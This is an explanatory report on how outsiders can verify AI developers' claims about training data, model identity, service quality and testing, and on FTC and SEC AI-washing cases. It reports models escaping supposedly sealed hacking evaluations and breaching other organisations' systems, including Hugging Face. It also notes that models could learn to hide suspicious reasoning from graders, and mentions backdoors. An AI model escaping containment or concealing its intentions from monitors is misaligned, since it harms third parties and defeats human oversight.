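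Zhang and colleagues consider three other kinds of evidence sound: a random marker hidden in a text before publication, a watermark, and a long passage that the model can be made to reproduce. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the model wasn't trained on the article, the chance that the true number is among the 1,000 to which the model assigns the highest probability is one in a million. Unlike the other tests, this one has a known error rate. But it can't help with a book that a company copied before anyone added a number, and a developer could remove such numbers when it cleans its data.

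Reproducing a long passage needs no such preparation. The passage should be long and unusual, because Shen and colleagues cite work in which models produced specific passages word for word without having trained on them. A failure to reproduce the novel would not show whether the model had trained on it.

### Precision and recall

A company's list of training data can include data the company didn't use or omit data it did. Shen and colleagues describe these errors using two terms from information retrieval, precision (the share of the listed data that the company used) and recall (the share of the data it used that appears on the list). If a company used 1,250 sources and lists 1,000 of them, the list has 100% precision and 80% recall.

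Checking precision is easier because the tester knows what to look for. The tester can compare the model's predictions on samples from the listed sources with its predictions on similar unseen text. To check recall, the tester has to guess what is missing. The novelist can test her own book, but if she finds no trace of it, she still knows nothing about the 250 unlisted sources. Recall also matters most to her, to someone worried about private medical records, and to a customer who wants to know whether the model trained on the benchmark questions. A company may have good legal reasons to omit a source it used, and it has little reason to list one it didn't use.

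Copyright lawsuits have provided some of the best evidence about recall, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge wrote in a June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Anthropic's model cards had revealed neither fact, because they described its data only in broad categories. The pirated copies went into a general library from which the company chose books for training, so seven million is not the number of books any one model was trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, filings unsealed in January 2025 included employees' messages about downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library.

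Legal discovery is slow and covers only what the plaintiffs request. The records may stay sealed, and a settlement can end the search. Discovery works best for authors and publishers, who can organise and afford a lawsuit.

### Proving what went into a training run

A developer could support claims about its training data by keeping evidence as it trains. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer gives a trusted auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the code and the copies of the model saved during training.

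Repeating the whole training run would take the auditor as much computation as the original, but Choi and colleagues found a check that takes less. Just after a model trains on a batch of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect gradually fades. If the developer claims that a batch came between the 40th and 41st saved copies, the improvement should appear in the 41st. If it appears elsewhere or not at all, the auditor can rerun that part of the training. The developer must also set the order of the data and the random starting point by an agreed procedure, because otherwise it could construct a false history that leads to the same finished model.

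The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original run, or $1.3 million for a run that cost $100 million. Their main weakness is that they will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. Rerunning random parts of the training wouldn't help much. If a developer falsified 10 of 1,000 segments and the auditor reran 20, the chance of rerunning at least one false segment would be about 18%. Missing such small changes might be acceptable to a publisher looking for a million stolen books, but not to someone looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with very few examples.

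Such a transcript would help check whether a developer disclosed all its training data (recall), as well as whether it used the data it disclosed (precision). *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that first trains on its own secret collection and then on approved data. A complete training history from the random starting point would expose the first stage. But that proposal also notes that companies may refuse to reveal so much about valuable models.

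Even an honest rerun of the training doesn't give exactly the same model, because computers round numbers and so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different chips add in different orders, and the resulting discrepancies could make a small change to the data hard to detect.

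*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Gensyn, trained with a method that forces every machine to calculate in the same order. Anyone can download the data and replay a training step on an ordinary computer, and the result should match the published one exactly. No volunteer could replay the entire run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. Any unchecked steps would matter, because a few are enough to insert a backdoor. The method is somewhat slower, and the model has only 1.6 billion parameters. A company that keeps its data secret could not use the public version of the method.

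Cryptography could in principle protect the secrets, because a zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a certain model produced an answer, that every training step was correct, and that the training or the finished model has some particular property. A proof of every training step would be the most informative about the data, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say it requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large models. *OVIG* (2026) also considers current systems too computationally demanding for routine use.

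Liang and colleagues therefore prove something narrower. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For the operations they tested, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. This is fast enough to be practical, but the proof certifies the model's performance on the auditor's text and does not directly show what the developer trained the model on.

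*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method closer to what the novelist needs. The developer keeps a chain of records that it can add to but not alter, and anyone can ask whether a given document was part of the training run. The method is designed to expose undeclared data, such as test questions, even when the developer publishes only the finished model. Like the other schemes, it is voluntary, and developers with something to hide are the least likely to take part.

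### Claims about how a developer trained its model

Some important claims concern the training process rather than the data. For example, OpenAI states that the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning (training by reward) are not given the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to look for signs of bad intentions. If graders gave lower scores for suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while behaving just as badly.

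A customer can't test a developer's claim that graders had no access to the model's reasoning during training. A model whose reasoning looks innocent might be innocent, or it might have learned from a grader to look that way. Membership inference doesn't help, because it tests what data the model was trained on, and this claim is about what the graders received. An auditor would need the grading code and records of the graders' inputs. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) criticized model cards for making general and unverifiable claims about the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and claims about graders are at least as hard to verify.

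Developers can also be wrong about their own training. Anthropic's correction about Claude Opus 4.5 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles concerned a basic fact, which files it had trained on. An honest company could easily make a wrong statement about graders too, because such a statement depends on software that many employees change over many months.

### What "open source" covers

Developers use the term "open source" for very different releases, so outsiders often can't make these checks themselves, even though the term implies that they can make many of them. *Training Witnesses* gives a simplified comparison.

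| What outsiders get | Paid access only | Open weights | Open training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and procedure | No | No | Yes |

Open-washing means calling a model open source while withholding parts that the term implies. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rated more than 45 systems for *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), marking each of 14 components, such as training data, code, documentation and licence, as open, partly open or closed. They found that many of the systems described as open source were open-weight at best, and that developers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. Separate ratings are more useful than a total, because a model with public data but a restrictive licence could get the same total as one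 with a permissive licence but undisclosed data, even though a researcher would want the first and a start-up the second.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. A developer must release the model's parameters and code, and describe all its training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data it can't legally share. Some critics think this defeats the main purpose of open source, since nobody can rebuild the model without the data. Supporters reply that a stricter rule would exclude models such as a medical model trained on patients' records. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a description of private data is complete.

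The open-source label is valuable in the EU because the AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. To qualify, providers must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. They don't have to publish the training data, so a model can qualify under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, and even exempt providers must publish a training data summary and have a copyright policy.

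There is a reasonable case for calling open-weight models open, because most users of open-source software want to run, change and share it, and weights under a permissive licence allow all three. Few people could afford to retrain a large model even if they had all its data. But Meta also called its Llama models open source when their licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. That requirement is hard to reconcile with any usual meaning of the term.

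"Open-weight" is the better name because it describes what the developer has released without suggesting that anyone can inspect the training data. Open weights are still useful without the data. A pharmacy that runs an open-weight model on its own computers knows that the same model will answer its customers tomorrow, even though it may not know what the model was trained on.

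## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Most businesses use a model through an API, a connection between programs, rather than running it on their own computers. Suppose Tern's maker pays a hosting company for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the company uses one with 8 billion to answer some of the requests. The answers would still be fluent and mostly right. No single answer would reveal the swap, because word selection is partly random and even the same model's answers to a question vary.

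Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which a seller can add, also made models from other companies much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

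Sellers who swap models usually do it to save money. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, while a 70-billion-parameter version needs only 140. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead, a form of compression called quantization, halves the memory a model needs. A seller that charges for the largest model but runs a smaller one needs far fewer chips. Sellers can also have more innocent reasons, such as sending requests to a less busy version when demand is high.

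### Why accuracy is a weak test

The obvious check is to test the service on questions with known answers. Suppose the advertised model gets 84% right and the seller sends a tenth of requests to a model that gets 64% right. The average falls by only 2 points, to 82%.

With 2,700 questions, an honest service's score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would flag a difference of more than 1.4 points. The test would catch the cheating service about 80% of the time, a probability called the test's power. With 200 questions, the power would be only about 13%. The 2,700 figure assumes that the tester already knows the advertised model's true accuracy. If they have to measure it too, they need to ask each service about 5,500 questions.

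Compression can be even harder to detect. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured accuracy of 78.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.8% for its 8-bit version. A seller could also recognise questions from a public benchmark and send only those to the real model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A better approach is to ask whether the service and a trusted copy of the model produce the same range of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from the trusted copy. For each prompt, the tester then counts how many positions match when two answers are placed side by side, and calculates:

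distance = average matches within the service's answers + average matches within the copy's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

If the service and the copy run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages within each set are both 60 but the average between them is 50, the distance is 60 + 60 − (2 × 50) = 20. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 20 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the copy.

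In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models (watermarking alters a model's word choices so others can recognise its text). It almost always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, in summer 2024. The tests covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine hosting companies, and each cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. A cheaper model could explain the differences, but so could compression, a watermark or a faulty setting. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that could alter the output. Liang co-founded one of those two, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses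 this connection and states that no hosting company saw the results before publication.

To test whether a service runs the model it names, the tester needs a trusted copy of that model for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, but for a closed model such as GPT-5 the only reference is the developer's own service. A customer can therefore compare a reseller's answers with OpenAI's, but can compare OpenAI's answers only with those it gave earlier.

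Cai and colleagues also found that a seller could defeat the test by swapping the model for only some of the answers. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service. They also compared commercial services with copies they ran themselves, with randomness switched off, and the answers to 100 prompts never matched exactly. Differences in chips and software probably explain this, so a small difference in output is poor evidence of a swap. They think the best solution is hardware that certifies which model it ran, but this requires the seller's cooperation.

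### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer test designed for partial swaps. The tester runs each of 200 answers through a copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability of every token. The less probable the tokens, the higher the answer's surprise. If the model's own answers would average a surprise of 40 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a surprise of 61 scores (61 − 40) / 6 = 3.5.

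Honest hosting companies choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These choices shift all the scores together, whereas a partial swap adds a few answers with very high scores. The tester adjusts the temperature used in the calculation until the average score is as close to zero as possible, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest services under 16 to 19 combinations of settings. In one of their four set-ups, the tester flags a service if more than five of its 200 answers score above 3.

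The table shows how often they detected a swap of 10% of requests.

| Advertised model | Cheaper model | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
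| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. The highest false alarm rate for any of 26 ordinary endpoints was 6.9%, and for most it was below 1%. A test costs less than $0.16 in service charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip. When Mei and colleagues set the limit for Gao's test to allow for the same honest settings, the test detected none of the 10% swaps they tried.

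When answers are long, the method nearly always misses a swap to the previous release of the same model, as served by its own developer. Even with 400 answers and a quarter of requests swapped, it caught the swap at most 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a host that has not upgraded could easily be running the previous release under the new name. Mei and colleagues created these swaps themselves by mixing answers, so the detection rates do not come from real cases of sellers cheating.

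The false alarm rates exclude ten endpoints with unusual but not necessarily dishonest settings. One openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it 99% of the time on longer answers. The test does allow for some compression, because Mei and colleagues treat compressed copies as legitimate, but Cai and colleagues would call an undisclosed compressed copy a substitution. A buyer needs to decide which definition to use before choosing a test. A seller could avoid this disagreement by stating the compression in its listing.

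A test can also be too sensitive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for random numbers and strings, because each model favours some over others. When they compared companies that claimed to host the same model, 14 of 15 pairs differed, which they attribute to compression and low-level software. When differences are this common, finding one is very weak evidence of cheating. For pairs of models that the method could tell apart well, it detected a 30% swap 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. They also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers to such tests.

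### Resellers of closed models

Some customers can't buy from the developer. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China or Russia. Others find the price too high. Many turn to unofficial resellers, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

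Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models from each of three popular resellers. They used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

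The 11 failures do not all suggest the same kind of fraud. Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the official GPT-5 price. But in four failures, the model served matched a newer or apparently larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap.

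Zhang and colleagues tested the program on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged endpoints that ran the model they named 3% of the time, and it missed swaps 5% of the time. With a 3% false-positive rate, the program would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 24 endpoints on average. The real false-positive rate may be higher, because a reseller can use settings or models that this test did not cover.

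Some of the matches may be wrong. On competition mathematics problems, the "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of those problems when the researchers ran it themselves. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the resellers did not use the same model for every request.

The largest fall in accuracy came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but all three resellers' versions scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. This is a conjecture, and cut-off answers or a wrong setting could also explain the fall. The result would be just as bad for a pharmacy whatever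 the cause, which is a good argument for testing performance as well as identity.

The resellers' models appeared safer than the official ones in some tests and less safe in others. The researchers scored how harmful the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a safety researcher who used the resellers would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it is. Under another jailbreak, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version scored 0.02, a difference that matters much less.

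Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports the conclusion that a reseller swapped the model but cannot prove it or show the seller's intent. Passing the check does not prove that a service is genuine either. The results apply to three resellers over a few months, not to the other 14. They are not evidence against OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, whose official services were the standard for comparison.

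### Changes in official services

Developers' own services also change without customers knowing, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse that August and September. From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third was in the software that selects the next token.

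Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page for customers, first reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. That was more than five weeks after the first fault appeared.

Outside tests would probably have missed the fault at first too. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 200 requests would contain only one or two misrouted requests. The fault also affected customers unevenly, because a customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers therefore had much worse service than average, while an auditor's account might have had no trouble.

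Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot confirm this from the text they receive. The company does sometimes trade quality for speed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming product, from high to medium. It told users through a message in the product and reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

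Two other changes made Claude Code worse without any change to the model. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. This lowered results by 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. A fault introduced on 26 March made the product discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

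The API was unaffected, so a test like the one Gao and colleagues designed would have found nothing wrong. To catch the March fault, a tester would have had to leave a Claude Code conversation idle for an hour, resume it, and compare the result with a session from before 26 March.

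## Incidents, regulators and courts

Customers noticed when Claude Code became forgetful, but they never see the tests a developer runs before release and have only the developer's description of them. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their descriptions had been wrong. Each had tested models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet, but models got out of both environments and into other organisations' computers.

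### Tests that were not sealed off

Anthropic runs some of its cybersecurity evaluations with an outside company, Irregular. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that neither company knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

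Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dates from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them, and published its account on 30 July. It calls the review proactive, which is fair in that the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, but it started the review because OpenAI had disclosed first.

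The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking whether the machines could open a web page would have been much easier, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand could have prevented the incidents. As with the customer conversations in Tern's training set, the description was false from the start, and the people who wrote it believed it.

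OpenAI did have controls meant to isolate its models from the internet, but they were weaker than the company had thought. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. In a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that its models had got past these controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

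OpenAI was slow to realise that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, and learned that they had already been cancelled and that its own models were behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in its technical report to missing several earlier warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months before it.

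Those admissions are credible because they damage OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the list is complete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked its outside reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the period when OpenAI missed the warnings.

Both incidents also left evidence on other people's computers, which made them harder to conceal. If a developer wrongly described a test and no outsider was affected, the only evidence would be in its own files. A regulator can demand those files only if the developer may have broken a law.

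### When a claim is deceptive

In the United States that law is usually the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material. Material means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

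The FTC can prove deception without showing that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that any customer believed the claim. This test suits AI claims well because outsiders can often show that a claim is wrong long before they can show why.

Tern's card left out the poor results for Spanish. The omission might well be deceptive, because a pharmacy could reasonably assume that the published results covered all its customers, and the FTC treats information that significantly involves health or safety as material. The case would be weaker if the company had published no results at all. An omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation. Even so, silence doesn't protect a company completely, because selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose.

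The FTC holds that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company that advertised its model as safe for children therefore could not rely on a qualification on page 90 of the system card. The FTC also judges an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, so it would presumably allow more technical shorthand in a system card for engineers than on a web page for parents.

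The FTC generally ignores puffery, exaggeration so obvious that ordinary customers don't take it seriously. Perplexity's statement that its browser agent can work like a human assistant might count as puffery. But the FTC refused to excuse a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to other inflated claims. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it or misrepresents the basis for it. A developer therefore couldn't defend a statement such as "we consider this model safe to release" just by calling it an opinion.

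The FTC scrutinizes cheap products less when people buy them often and can easily judge them for themselves, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. By that reasoning, a claim about training data or monitoring needs more scrutiny than a claim that a chatbot writes cheerful emails.

### Evidence before the claim

A year later the FTC (1984) confirmed a second requirement, substantiation. Anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and they must have that basis before they publish. A company without one breaks the law even if its claim later turns out to be true. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim, without proving the claim false, which would be difficult for many claims about AI.

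If an advertisement refers to a kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Tern's card refers to "extensive testing" on overdoses, so its maker would need extensive tests. If a claim mentions no evidence, the FTC considers what would happen if it were false, how much the evidence would cost, and what experts in the field would think reasonable, so a claim about overdoses would need much better support than one about typing speed.

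Later evidence doesn't excuse a company that had none when it made a claim, but it can still help, because the FTC often considers it inappropriate to sue over a claim that has proved true.

It is less clear what evidence is enough to support a claim about AI. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the standards are still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. A benchmark score might not be enough if the model had memorised the questions, or if the benchmark didn't measure the advertised property.

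### Claimed and measured figures

The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, have settled several cases in which the regulator alleged or found that a company's claims about its AI did not match its actual systems.

| Company and product | Claim | What the regulator alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | No accuracy claims without evidence |
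| IntelliVision, face recognition | Millions of faces in training; zero gender or racial bias | About 100,000 people in training; error rates varied by sex and region of birth | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests |
| Evolv, weapons scanner | Detects all weapons; cuts labour costs by 70% | Missed a seven-inch knife; 50% false alarm rate at a higher sensitivity | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
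| Delphia, investment adviser | AI that learns from clients' data to pick investments | It had no such AI | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | False | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto, drive-through ordering | 95% of orders without intervention | Workers abroad handled most orders | No financial penalty |

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. The 98.3% figure was a real result, but only for academic text. Workado never tested the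 detector on the kind of writing its customers submitted, although the students had published results for non-academic text.

The FTC misdescribed one of the test results for Workado's detector. In its press release, it gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general text as 53% and called it no better than a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, and its overall accuracy was up to 74.5%. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written ones. Given 100 texts of each kind, it would catch 53 of the AI-written ones and wrongly flag about four of the human-written ones, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag about 50. That difference matters a great deal to students who fear a false accusation. Workado's claim was still far from the truth, but the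 complaint is a more reliable source than the press release for the measured figure.

IntelliVision's figures show why a developer should say what it is counting. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had pictures of about 100,000 people and used software to make several variants of each, which can add many images but no new faces. The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, its programs were not among the best 100 at recognising that two pictures showed the same person. IntelliVision had submitted the programs itself and the results were public, so a customer could have checked the accuracy claim, but not the one about training.

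The claim of "zero gender or racial bias" was harder to judge, because people disagree about what bias means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, did not accept that an unbiased program must have equal error rates for every group. He still supported the charge because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", so in his view it needed evidence for every reasonable meaning, including equal error rates. The same reasoning could apply to "safe" or "aligned", so a developer that leaves such a word undefined may need evidence for several meanings instead of one.

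The evidence against Evolv is less exact. The FTC alleged that its scanner missed a knife that was later used to stab a student at a school in October 2022. One missed knife refutes a claim to detect all weapons, but it doesn't establish a detection rate. Officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanner stopped half of the people without weapons, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 bags every morning. A setting that catches more knives also flags more laptops and water bottles, so Evolv could have reported either a good detection rate or a good false alarm rate by choosing the setting. Buyers needed both rates from the same setting.

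### Claims made to investors

The Presto, Delphia and Global Predictions cases involved AI-washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. The SEC (2024) announced its settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, together. It found that from 2019 to 2023, Delphia used official filings, a press release and its website to claim AI capabilities it did not have. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

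Presto's claim is closer to those in a system card, because it was a success rate that depended on how the company defined human intervention. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its product eliminated human order taking. In the first version that used Presto's own technology, a person had to step in on every order. In a later version, people entered about 70% of the orders. According to the SEC's order, Presto could still report a rate of 95% because it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by workers in the Philippines and India. The company also reported similar rates for machines that ran on another firm's AI, without disclosing whose technology it was. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that the settlement involved no money.

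Investors who sue on their own have had less success. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reviewed nine rulings on AI-related suits up to June 2025, and in every one the court had dismissed at least part of the case. Judges wanted concrete facts showing that the AI could not do what the company had claimed.

Courts have mostly applied the same standard in 2026. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, concluded from two rulings that a suit can proceed only if it identifies a specific, checkable statement about the present, along with internal facts from the same time that contradict it. In April a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed an investor's suit against a data engineering company. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2026), the investor had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, that the company had the required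 state of mind, or that the statements had caused the loss. This appears to be the case against Innodata, which was dismissed with the option for the investor to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*.

Investors who sue need inside facts to survive a motion to dismiss, but they usually can't demand the company's documents until they have survived it. A dismissal at that stage is therefore weak evidence that the company's claims were true. Whether an employee is willing to talk may affect the result more than the size of the gap between the claimed and actual system.

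A Delaware court reached a different result in a fraud case that was further along. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick decided part of the case without a trial and did not accept that false claims about AI were mere puffery. A company that presents its AI as a working product to attract investment can be liable for fraud if the product doesn't work. Whether a claim states a present fact or a hope matters in the investor suits too. A court can test "our system takes orders without human help" but probably not "our system will transform restaurants".

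### Cases and proposals that are still pending

None of the settled cases involved a developer of leading models, but that may change. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Texas and Florida have also brought suits. Their allegations are unproven, and the number of states suing doesn't make any one allegation more likely to be true, because states can rely on the same documents or news reports.

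The FTC is also investigating the AI industry more broadly, an approach it has doubted before. In its 1984 statement, it gave up industry-wide "rounds", in which it publicly sent similar demands for evidence to many companies, because they were expensive and achieved little or nothing that single cases did not. It also expected that investigations of this kind would rarely become public before they ended. If the current one follows that pattern, customers may wait a long time to learn what the FTC finds.

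In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on suppressed accuracy. Under the 1983 test for deception, an inaccurate answer is deceptive only if it differs from what customers reasonably expected, the developer created or failed to correct that expectation, and the difference matters to them. Suppose Tern's maker stops it from discussing lethal doses. A customer gets a less complete answer but is not misled if the website states this restriction, though the same restriction could be deceptive if the website promises complete answers to every question about medicines.

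One objection to any such rule is that somebody must decide what the accurate answer would have been. This is usually easy for a dose, but may be impossible for a disputed political or moral question. Ferguson declined to define "bias" for much the same reason, and "accuracy" is no easier to define when the facts are in dispute. A developer might also remove a useful safeguard for fear that regulators would treat it as suppression. Requiring developers to disclose the safeguard would avoid most of this problem, because customers could judge for themselves whether they wanted it.

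### How much weight the cases can bear

Investigators obtained facts that no outsider could have found by using the products. A drive-through customer cannot tell that the voice taking the order depends on a worker in Manila, and testing IntelliVision's software with photographs would not have revealed how many people were in its training set. Legal cases are therefore especially useful for checking claims about training data and human labour, which usually only the developer can verify.

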